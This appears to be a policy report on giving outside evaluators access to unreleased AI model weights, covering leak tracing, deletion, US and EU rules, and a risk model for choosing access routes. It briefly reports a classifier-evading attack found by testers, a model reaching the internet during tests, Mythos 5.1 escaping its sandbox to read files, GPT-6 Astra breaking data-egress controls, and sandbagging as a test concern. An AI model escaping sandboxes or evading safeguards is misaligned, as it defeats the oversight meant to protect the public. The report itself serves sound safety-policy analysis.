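NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that America's CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part in the evaluations, and new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments. NIST doesn't say that any developer handed over weights.

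Descriptions of earlier work are more detailed but don't mention weights either. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the testers had access to early versions of its safeguards, internal documents and live scores from the classifiers that block harmful requests. They found an attack that worked across many requests and evaded detection so well that Anthropic redesigned the system. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says OpenAI let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) read its safety monitors' reasoning and turned off the system that bans abusive accounts. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. AISI called this "in-depth model access", but the companies describe it as work on the defences of hosted products.

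| Case | Was the model already on sale? | Did the government hold the weights? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and the NNSA, from 2024 | Yes | Unclear | Evaluation |
| o3 at Los Alamos, 2025 | Yes | Almost certainly | Government research |
| Models tested by CAISI and AISI, 2025 and 2026 | In some cases no | No sign of it | Evaluation |

There is no public case of a government holding the weights of an unreleased commercial model to evaluate it. One could exist in secret, especially since the new agreements allow classified testing. But we can't tell from public cases how well developers and governments would handle such a transfer.

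### Marking each copy

If a developer sends the same files to five laboratories and the files appear online, the developer can't tell which laboratory leaked them. Putting a different hidden mark in each copy can make the leak traceable. If Meta had marked each copy of LLaMA this way, it might have been able to work out whose download had spread.

One method of marking a copy is to change selected weights very slightly, in a pattern that only someone with a secret key can detect. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version with a separate key for each user and reports nearly 100% detection after setting 10% of a model's neurons to zero. Developers can read this kind of mark only if they have the leaked file.

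A fingerprint, by contrast, shows up in the model's answers, so a developer can look for it even if the thief only offers the model through a website. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) train a model to give unusual answers to secret prompts. For each natural-looking prompt of 16 tokens, they rank the model's possible next tokens by probability, skip the top ones that together make up about 80% of it, and pick one of the next three at random. This answer is sensible but uncommon, so training the model to give it does little harm. They put 24,576 of these fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B without a notable loss of ability.

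A developer must avoid accusing the wrong laboratory. Suppose it checks *M* fingerprints, and picked each answer from *k* candidates. Nasery and colleagues show that the chance of an unrelated model giving at least *m* matching answers is no more than about

exp(−2(*m* − *M*/*k*)² / *M*)

With 100 fingerprints and three candidates each, an unrelated model should match at most about 33 on average. Its chance of matching 70 is around two in a trillion, so the developer could still identify its model if retraining had erased 30 of the 100 fingerprints.

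### Whether the marks survive

Many marks survive ordinary changes to a model. *LineageMark* (2026) put four marks into the weights of one model and could read all of them perfectly after compression to 8 bits, and more than 90% of each after compression to 4 bits. The marks also survived five light forms of fine-tuning, including low-rank adaptation. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that most of its models kept their fingerprints through fine-tuning on general instructions and on medical conversations.

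Other methods do worse. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), two older kinds of fingerprint survived none of the fine-tuning setups tested, while a new kind survived all of them. *MarkTune* (2025) tested a mark that appears as a statistical pattern in the model's text. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method recognised 96.4% of marked text from the original model, 75.4% after the model was compressed to 8 bits, and 58.4% after it was merged with another model. *OpenStamp* (2026) compared several marks of this type in Llama 2 7B and found that all weakened as fine-tuning continued.

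A mark is much less likely to survive if a thief is trying to remove it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) designed attacks on ten recent fingerprinting methods and got past all of them while keeping the models useful, so a developer shouldn't count on a mark surviving a skilled attacker.

Two recipients can also work together. They can compare their copies to find the marks where they differ, and average the two sets of weights to blur them. *BlackCATT* (2026) studied this in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model, and found that giving each participant a different mark wasn't enough. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) borrowed a defence from older work on tracing pirated media. Each copy gets a long string of hidden bits, chosen so that any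 two copies have many bits in common. Colluders can't find the positions where their copies agree, so the blended copy still resembles theirs more than anyone else's. The paper's experiments used classifiers, which are much simpler than large language models.

Another drawback of marks for evaluation is that they change the weights, so no recipient's hash will match the published model's. The developer could fix this by releasing its marking program and the key after publication. Anyone could then mark the public weights and check that the resulting hash matches the evaluator's, provided the program always gives the same result.

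Even a mark that survives can only help identify a leak afterwards. It may deter an employee tempted to share the files with friends, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service, which would run the model in secret and never let the developer examine it.

### Why deletion is hard to prove

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so inspecting the original can't show whether someone copied it. The evaluator can show the developer an empty drive but can't prove that no other drive holds a copy.

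The number of files to delete also grows during testing. If evaluators fully fine-tune a one-terabyte model 40 times and save each result, they create 40 terabytes of new models. Automatic backups may contain more copies. The retrained versions have different hashes from the original, so a search for the original's hash would not find them.

A facility can make deletion easier by storing the weights only in encrypted form, with the key in a tamper-resistant chip. Destroying the chip makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. This doesn't help if someone copied the unencrypted weights from memory while the model was running.

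A developer can prove that a single device no longer holds the weights. The developer sends the device enough random data to fill all its storage, then a key, and the device returns a hash of the data computed with that key. The device can't start computing the hash until the key arrives, so it must first store all the random data, which leaves no room for the weights. The proof works only if the developer knows exactly how much storage the device has, and it doesn't rule out copies on other devices. A classified facility probably wouldn't let an outsider run the check.

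In practice the developer would have to rely on records. Two people could sign for each numbered drive and witness its destruction, and an inspector with the right clearance could review the logs. These steps would detect careless handling, but they would not detect a government deliberately keeping a copy.

As with a leak, evaluators' failure to delete their copy does the most harm if the developer decides to withhold the model. Their copy would then be one of the few in existence, and they might also have kept versions they had trained to be more dangerous.

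### One store for many developers' weights

A facility that tests models from every leading developer would be a very attractive target for spies, who could steal all the models in one break-in. Deleting each copy promptly after testing reduces this risk. A facility that tests 12 models a year for 30 days each would then hold about one at a time, rather than accumulating 12 by the end of the year. The facility can also give each model its own machines, keys and staff, so that nobody can reach more than one.

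Governments have lost dangerous digital tools before. In 2016 a CIA employee stole a large part of the agency's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks started publishing the next year. The CIA's internal review put the theft at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure would be enough for 34 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight. The review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. It also concluded that the agency might never have noticed the theft if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of publishing them.

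The best reply to this objection is that a government facility can be much safer than the average evaluator, and perhaps safer than some developers. But that depends on the facility, and a security clearance doesn't make its holder trustworthy. Before sending a copy, the developer should ask how the facility controls drives, passwords and backups, and should refuse to send one if the facility keeps the answer secret.

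### Agencies that keep or use the model

An agency might find a model useful and want to keep it. A contract can limit use of the copy to evaluation, but a company would have difficulty enforcing that against its own government, especially when the work is done in a classified building.

Developers might hesitate to send weights to a government facility after seeing a dispute in early 2026 over government use of Claude. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded unrestricted use of the model, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use it for mass surveillance of Americans or to operate weapons without human involvement. On President Trump's orders, the Department of Energy then started reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. The dispute concerned a model in government use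 rather than one under evaluation.

The agency would gain little by keeping the ordinary version unless the developer withheld the model from release. An agency that spies on other countries also has a conflict of interest when it tests a model's hacking skills, because it may want to use the flaws the model finds before anyone fixes them.

Giving the copy to a body whose only job is evaluation would be safer, but governments can change such bodies. CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

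### Small private laboratories

A small laboratory is less likely than a government to use the model for its own purposes, but its security is usually weaker. It may have a few dozen employees, no guards and rented computers. Even a specialist can make a serious mistake. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in August 2026 Meta disclosed a case like Anthropic's, in which a configuration error during Irregular's tests let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service.

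Private evaluators could work in a facility that is already secure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a role for research centres that the US government funds but doesn't run directly, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

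The proposal covers classified tests of hacking ability under Executive Order 14409, where the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The centres would check the assessments, but the agencies would make the final decisions. The centres could also host visiting evaluators who needed to retrain an open-weight model before release. This would add time and cost, but much less than building a secure laboratory for each evaluator. The centres would still depend on the government for nearly all their work, so they would be less independent of it than of developers.

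### Export controls and the order of testing

Sending weights to another country may also require permission. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with the most computation, with exceptions for many recipients in allied countries. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the department said it would rescind the rule.

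The government can also restrict access to models by nationality. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that earlier in 2026 the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Such a restriction could affect an evaluator in California as well as one in London, since many evaluators in the United States employ foreign researchers.

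Such restrictions are poorly suited to open-weight releases, because American export rules generally don't apply to technology that anyone can freely obtain. A developer might need a licence to send a model to British testers, but not to publish its weights the next day.

Britain's access to American models became less certain during 2026. In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

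On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan reports that a senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. By 11 October, the White House had reversed the request and American developers could again give AISI early access, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

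The official's reason makes some sense for a model that can break into computer networks, because each additional recipient could leak it. But if each institute needs 20 business days, testing in sequence takes 40, compared with 20 if they test at the same time. A developer with a fixed launch date would probably cut the second test short.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on how the institutes get access. If each needs a copy of the weights, testing in sequence means only one copy has to be outside the developer's control at a time, provided the first institute deletes its copy before the second receives one. If both use a remote interface, they can test at the same time without any copy leaving the developer.

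## What laws and standards require developers to provide

US federal law does not require developers to let outsiders test a model before its weights are published. EU law lets the European Commission demand access to a model, but this power is hard to use before release. The other instruments are voluntary codes and standards, a bill that Congress has not passed, and an unpublished White House framework.

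### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown how well a model could hack. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". This access would be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

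The order doesn't define access, so either a prompt interface or a drive containing the weights would satisfy it. It also doesn't set a security standard, and under its final section it creates no right that a developer could enforce against the government. If an agency lost a developer's weights, the developer would need a separate contract or another law to make a claim.

The order covers only models with advanced hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides which ones qualify, using a classified benchmark. The order would not cover a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

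The time limit is also short. The order sets a maximum of 30 consecutive days, so a developer could offer less. Even the full period contains only 20 to 22 weekdays, which barely meets the 20 business days in Charnock and colleagues' lowest access level. The period is also tied to the release to trusted partners, a stage that a developer publishing weights might skip.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also notes that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The order relies on existing budgets and provides no new money to protect these systems.

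### The unpublished framework

Officials showed the finished framework to AI companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its terms, citing people briefed on the meetings. During the 30-day review, which would involve officials from several agencies, the models would be stored in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release.

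These are the most specific protections reported for any American pre-release scheme, but Axios doesn't identify who would run the storage. Developers would have to send copies of their weights if the government runs it, while officials might get only remote access if the developers do.

The preference for nearly finished versions makes it more likely that the government tests the model people will use, but it leaves less time to fix problems. For an open-weight model, testers would also need a version with its safeguards removed or permission to fine-tune, and no reported part of the framework guarantees either.

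The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the government has refused to publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text on 1 September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government replied on 30 October and withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government argued that unauthorised disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

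There is a good case for keeping the hacking benchmark secret, but a much weaker one for hiding the access rules. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the programme works (Mitchell, 2026, in *SCOOP*). Secrecy also prevents outside security experts from checking whether the promised protections are adequate.

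### Whether the framework covers open-weight models

The order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework apparently did. Axios reported that the framework defined a covered model as closed-source, and that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also cites three people familiar with the policy who described an exemption for open-weight models.

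The exemption for open-weight models was in doubt almost immediately. On 5 August, Mitchell reported that officials were considering adding these models. By 13 August, the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities, according to a WIRED report cited in PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that this change took effect. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models covered as one of the framework's unknowns. The only version of the framework among the withheld records predates the reported change. Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the text reportedly completed by 1 August, so the lack of a later version in those records doesn't show that officials abandoned the idea. The last version described in public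 exempts open-weight models, but a later revision may exist.

The exemption makes a difference only for open-weight models dangerous enough to meet the government's threshold, and these are the models that most need testing before release. One argument for the exemption is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones, but a model below the threshold wouldn't be covered anyway.

A better argument for leaving out open-weight models is that the framework depends on cooperation. Many of the strongest ones come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to send them to the American government. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). This explains why the framework can't cover every open-weight model, but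 it isn't a reason to leave out American ones.

### How voluntary the framework is

By its own terms, the order does not require a license or preclearance to publish a model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the government has created such a requirement in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and widened it only after officials approved.

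A developer who saw these events might well decide to hand over whatever the government asked for, including weights. But informal pressure sets no fixed limits on what officials can request and guarantees no protection for what the developer hands over. Such pressure also works less well for open weights, because the government can't take a published model off the market as it did with Anthropic's.

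California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't entitle assessors to any particular access.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and make participation compulsory for developers of the largest models. On request, a developer would have to provide the materials needed for the tests, which could include:

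- the model's weights
- its underlying code
- its training data
- the software that runs it
- details of its architecture and training.

The developer could not deploy the model without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill defines deployment to include release outside the developer's custody, which would cover publishing weights. Of the instruments discussed here, the bill most clearly requires developers to provide weights.

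The bill gives developers much less protection in return. It provides for classified testing, and the Department of Energy already runs laboratories that handle nuclear secrets. But the bill sets no security standard for the machines that would hold the weights and no deadline for deleting them, and it provides no compensation for a leak. It also lets the department ask for the weight files without first considering whether a remote interface or an enclave would be enough.

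Its threshold could miss important open-weight models. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A common estimate of training computation is

6 × active parameters × training tokens

where the active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, one-eleventh of the threshold. Such a model could still be among the strongest available for download. A law aimed at dangerous releases should therefore also cover smaller models that do well on an initial test of dangerous skills.

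### The Commission's powers under Article 92

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models. The Commission can check whether a developer is complying with the Act if the documents it requested from the developer are not enough, or investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

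Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may request access to a model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights. The phrase is broad enough to include remote fine-tuning or access through an enclave, and the Commission might argue that it also covers a copy of the weights. The Commission must give reasons and a deadline with each request. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

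The Act is more specific than the American order about protecting what developers provide. Article 78 requires the authorities to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, take effective cybersecurity measures, and delete data once they no longer need it. These duties would be important if the Commission received weights, but they don't specify how strong an attacker its systems should withstand.

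Article 92 of the EU AI Act is a reasonable tool for supervising a hosted model, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether weights should become public, mainly because of timing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer could dispute a request for access made before release. After an open-weight release, the Commission could download the model and test it, but an order to restrict or withdraw it would come too late.

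### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers testing before release. It is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU AI Act. OpenAI and Mistral signed it, while Meta refused.

The Code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with two main exceptions: when the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the developer looked for suitable evaluators early enough but found none. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the subject, suitable information security and an agreement to protect confidential material. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without express permission. Few of the other instruments include protections for both sides'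 confidential information.

It is less precise about how deep the access should go. Evaluators must receive "appropriate" access, which can follow best practice, the state of the art or a "more innovative" process. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their access levels:

| Wording in the Code | Access level | Main reason for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | AL1, black-box | Developers already give evaluators this kind of access before release |
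| State of the art | AL2, grey-box | Some developers have offered fine-tuning, control over sampling and log-probabilities |
| More innovative | AL3, white-box | No outside evaluator had publicly tried it on a closed model |

For monitoring after release, Measure 3.5 of the Code requires developers to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, together with their chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues reason that the cost and security risk are much the same before release, so evaluators should get the same versions then, and AL1 should include versions with safeguards removed. This inference is sensible, but a developer could argue that the requirement would appear in the pre-release rules if it were meant to apply before release.

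They base the case for fine-tuning on Appendix 3.3, which requires tests of whether safeguards withstand attack. For AL3, they rely on Appendix 3.2, which covers eliciting a model's full capability and avoiding sandbagging, and they note that custom loss functions or access to activations could help with both. The minimum of 20 business days comes from Appendix 3.4 and applies to most systemic risks.

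Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, and that following best practice or the state of the art won't necessarily be enough to comply. Defining access by what developers already do also means that white-box access remains an optional innovation if none of them offers it. The standard can also weaken when developers withdraw access. Part of the evidence for AL2 is that OpenAI offered fine-tuning to customers, a service it is now closing.

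### How European rules treat open-weight models

The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model above would fall just below the threshold, so the Commission would have to designate the model on its own initiative. Offering weights for download counts as placing a model on the market, even if the developer is outside Europe.

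The Code also supports fine-tuning an open-weight model more strongly than the three access standards do. Under the Code, developers trying to draw out a model's capabilities should match the realistic abilities of people who might misuse it. Safeguards should also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking account of how the developer plans to release the model. For a model that anyone can download, both provisions suggest testing with fine-tuning. On this reading, an evaluator could ask for AL2 access to an open-weight model even if it was only a modest improvement on the last one. This isn't explicit in the Code, and a developer could reply that its own staff had already done the fine-tuning.

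Signatories to the Code must protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. The measures include encrypting the files, keeping a register of every place that stores them, and screening people who could gain access to the weights. A copy at an evaluator's laboratory would need the same protection, because the model is still unreleased. The Code exempts a model from these security rules if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

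The Code lists possible access routes for evaluations after release, including an API, work on the developer's premises, hardware the developer supplies, and downloadable weights. A small amendment could extend all of these except downloadable weights to the weeks before release.

### AEF-1 and industry guidance

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard written by evaluators that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". According to Charnock and colleagues, it also recommends giving evaluators system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities where relevant.

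"Sufficient" is nearly as vague as the Code's "appropriate", but it depends on the test rather than on what other developers do. If evaluators are testing whether a safeguard survives retraining, a prompt interface isn't sufficient, however common it is. AEF-1 also recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune any model that users will be able to fine-tune. Users can fine-tune any open-weight model, so AEF-1 comes closer than the laws above to calling for the right test.

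No developer has to follow AEF-1. An evaluator can refuse an assignment that doesn't meet it, or report publicly which conditions the developer failed to meet. Either may be difficult for a small organisation that depends on the developer for future access.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has also published guidance on third-party assessments. The guidance leaves the developer and the assessor to agree on access based on the purpose of the assessment and the security risks. This flexibility is useful when both sides want a thorough test, but it doesn't help an evaluator if the developer would prefer a shallow one.

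### Clauses for a mandate

A law requiring access before an open-weight release would have to settle several matters that the existing instruments leave open.

| Instrument | Route | Versions supplied | Protection for the weights | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Not specified | Not specified | "Appropriate" requirements, with details unpublished | Up to 30 days |
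| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Weights handed over on request | Not specified | Classified testing, but no security standard | Not specified |
| Article 92 of the AI Act | APIs or other technical means | Not specified | Confidentiality, cybersecurity and deletion | No fixed period for testing |
| Code of Practice | Listed only for monitoring after release | Fewest-mitigation versions required for monitoring after release | Detailed rules for developers, general ones for evaluators | At least 20 business days for most risks |

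The clause on the access route should start with what evaluators need to do to the model. For an open-weight release, they need at least to fine-tune it on their own data without a content filter, choose the training settings and query the result. The clause could also require that evaluators be able to read and change activations when they are testing for sandbagging or whether the model recognizes tests. The developer could then choose any route that allowed these operations. An agency that wanted a copy of the weights would have to explain in writing why access without a copy wouldn't work. The detailed list of operations belongs in regulations, which an agency can update more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

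The clause on versions should cover the hashed release files, any compressed copies the developer plans to publish, and a version made from the same files but without safeguards. If the developer changes the weights after testing, evaluators should repeat the tests whose results the change could affect.

Evaluators and developers both need security duties. Anyone who receives a copy of the weights should have an independent security review first and protect the copy at least as well as the developer does. The law should set deadlines for reporting a breach and for deleting the files, including any versions the evaluators have trained. It should also specify who pays if the weights leak, even when the holder is a government agency. The developer should protect the evaluators' questions and training data, and should not use either to change the model before the tests end.

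The testing period should begin once the evaluators have run their first successful job. If setup takes a week of a 30-day period, they lose five of their 20 to 22 working days. A minimum of 20 business days from then would be a reasonable starting point, with an extension for each day the developer's systems were unavailable. The developer should also have to wait for the results before publishing the weights. Otherwise, it could comply with every other clause and still release the model on the last day of testing, before anyone had analysed the final runs.

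## Choosing an access route: a worked comparison

The setup times in this table are rough estimates, because no developer has published figures for a white-box test of an unreleased model. They assume that both sides have already signed a contract.

| Route | Tests permitted | Main leak path | Who controls the machines | Setup time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | Nearly all, within the hours and computing time the developer allows | A visitor or tampered software copies files out | Developer | About a week |
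| Remote interface | Prompting and fine-tuning, plus activations and gradients if the interface supports them | Stolen login details, or slow recovery of weights through internal values | Developer | About three working days if the interface exists, months if it doesn't |
| Secure enclave | Any test in a program both sides have approved | A physical attack on the machine, or results that carry hidden data | Developer, evaluator or cloud provider | Two weeks or more |
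| Transferred copy | All, including tests that use classified knowledge | Theft from the evaluator, or a copy nobody deleted | Evaluator | About two weeks |

### A rule for weighing tests against leaks

A simple comparison of routes needs five quantities:

- *r* is the chance that the model is too dangerous to publish.
- *d* is the chance that the route's tests reveal the danger, if there is one.
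- *p* is the chance that the weights leak.
- *H* is the harm if dangerous weights become public.
- *L* is the developer's commercial loss from a leak.

If the model is dangerous, its weights stay private only if the tests reveal the danger and nobody leaks the files. The chance of both is *d*(1 − *p*), so the weights become public with probability 1 − *d*(1 − *p*). Multiplying this by *r* and *H* gives the expected harm, and adding the commercial risk gives

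expected loss = *rH*[1 − *d*(1 − *p*)] + *pL*

The route doesn't change *r* or *H*, so on safety alone the better route is the one with the higher *d*(1 − *p*), which we call its score.

Publishing without outside tests scores zero, and any route that sometimes finds a danger and doesn't always leak scores higher. So under this rule, the risk of a leak is a reason to choose a safer route, but not a safety reason to skip testing a model that the developer would otherwise publish.

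### A remote interface against a transferred copy

The figures in this example are assumed. Suppose evaluators using a remote interface find 60% of dangers, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak. Multiplying the share of dangers found by the chance of no leak gives a score of 0.6 × 0.999, or 0.599. With a transferred copy, they find 80% of dangers but the chance of a leak is 1 in 50, so the score is 0.8 × 0.98, or 0.784. The copy is clearly better by this measure, and remains so unless its chance of a leak exceeds about 25%.

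The result depends much more on *d* than on *p*. If a better interface raised *d* for remote access from 0.6 to 0.785, the two routes would score the same. That seems achievable, since remote fine-tuning of a safeguards-removed version would have revealed most of what the published experiments did. A site visit could score higher than both, at 0.796 with *d* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.005.

### Adding recipients

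If ten recipients each have an independent 2% chance of leaking their copy, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. If *d* stays at 0.8, the score for distributing copies falls to 0.654. That is still higher than the remote interface's score, but with 15 recipients it would be lower.

A larger group of evaluators should also find more. Each extra copy multiplies the chance of no leak by 0.98, so adding a recipient is worthwhile only if it raises *d* from 0.8 to at least about 0.816. A specialist in a neglected subject might easily do that, but a tenth laboratory running the same public benchmarks probably wouldn't.

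With remote access, an extra evaluator only has to raise *d* from 0.6 to 0.6006. The risk of a weight leak would therefore be a poor reason to exclude an institute that works remotely. This is relevant to the dispute over AISI's access that Kelly (2026) covered in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

### Why developers and the public may disagree

Suppose *r* is 5%, *H* is $10 billion, *L* is $100 million, and the developer expects to bear 1% of any public harm through lawsuits or a damaged reputation.

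| Expected loss | Remote interface | Transferred copy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the public | $200 million | $108 million |
| Commercial loss | $0.1 million | $2 million |
| Developer's own loss, including 1% of the harm | $2.1 million | $3.1 million |

The public is $92 million better off with the copy, but the developer is $1 million worse off, so even a developer acting in good faith would choose the remote interface. It would choose the copy if it expected to bear about 2% of the harm, which is one argument for making developers liable.

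The disagreement should be smaller for open-weight models, because a developer that plans to release the weights loses less from a leak. If *L* were $20 million, this developer would prefer the copy too.

### When a finding doesn't stop the release

The rule assumes that the developer withholds a model once tests show it is dangerous, which doesn't always happen with hosted models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI still released it widely after strengthening its refusals, monitoring and access controls.

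The developer of a hosted model can also release it gradually, customer by customer. Officials asked OpenAI to do this with GPT-5.6, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Neither option works for weights that anyone can download. The remaining choices are expensive, so the developer of such a model has more reason to dispute a worrying result.

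If the developer acts on only a fraction *w* of the dangers that tests reveal, the score becomes *dw*(1 − *p*). The ranking stays the same if *w* is the same for every route, but *w* may differ. For example, a developer might not believe a government facility that can't explain a classified result. In the example above, the copy loses its lead if the developer acts on the facility's findings less than 76% as often as on findings from remote testing.

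The rule also doesn't account for false alarms, which could keep a safe and useful model from the public. Charnock and colleagues expect false alarms to become rarer as access improves, because evaluators can repeat tests and have more context for the results.

### Leaks with a common cause

Ten recipients may not leak independently, because they might rent computers from the same supplier or run the same flawed software. If each recipient's risk is 2%, a shared cause makes the chance of at least one leak lower than 18%, because the leaks tend to happen together. In the extreme case, where either all ten leak or none do, that chance is 2%.

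The more serious problem is that a single cause, such as the model itself, could make the 2% figure wrong for everyone at once. Anthropic reports that during outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (a restricted test environment) to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but a model that can do this in one laboratory can probably do it in every laboratory that uses the same sandbox.

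OpenAI tested this ability directly with 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses internally. GPT-6 Astra broke 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. Astra's successes included one of three programs that control which data can leave a network, and such a program might enforce an outbound data limit. The result suggests that leaks are more likely with dangerous models than with harmless ones, though it doesn't show that Astra could have escaped, because OpenAI has further layers of protection behind this software. The safety part of the rule depends only on the dangerous models. If *p* for a dangerous model were 0.1 instead of 0.02, a single copy would score 0.72, still well ahead of the remote interface.

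Hurel and colleagues point out that stolen credentials and forgotten accounts make every type of access riskier, including remote access. But ten remote evaluators with a 0.1% risk each would raise the total risk to only about 1%.

### When the test version is worse than the original

Evaluators may hold a version that could do more harm than the one the developer plans to publish. If a leaked test version does *k* times the harm of the original, the expected public harm becomes

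*rH*[(1 − *d*)(1 − *p*) + *kp*]

The first part covers dangerous models that the tests miss and the developer publishes, and the second covers leaks. With a single copy, the remote interface becomes the better choice only when *k* reaches about 11. With ten copies, that threshold falls to about 1.3, which a version trained on expert data could plausibly exceed.

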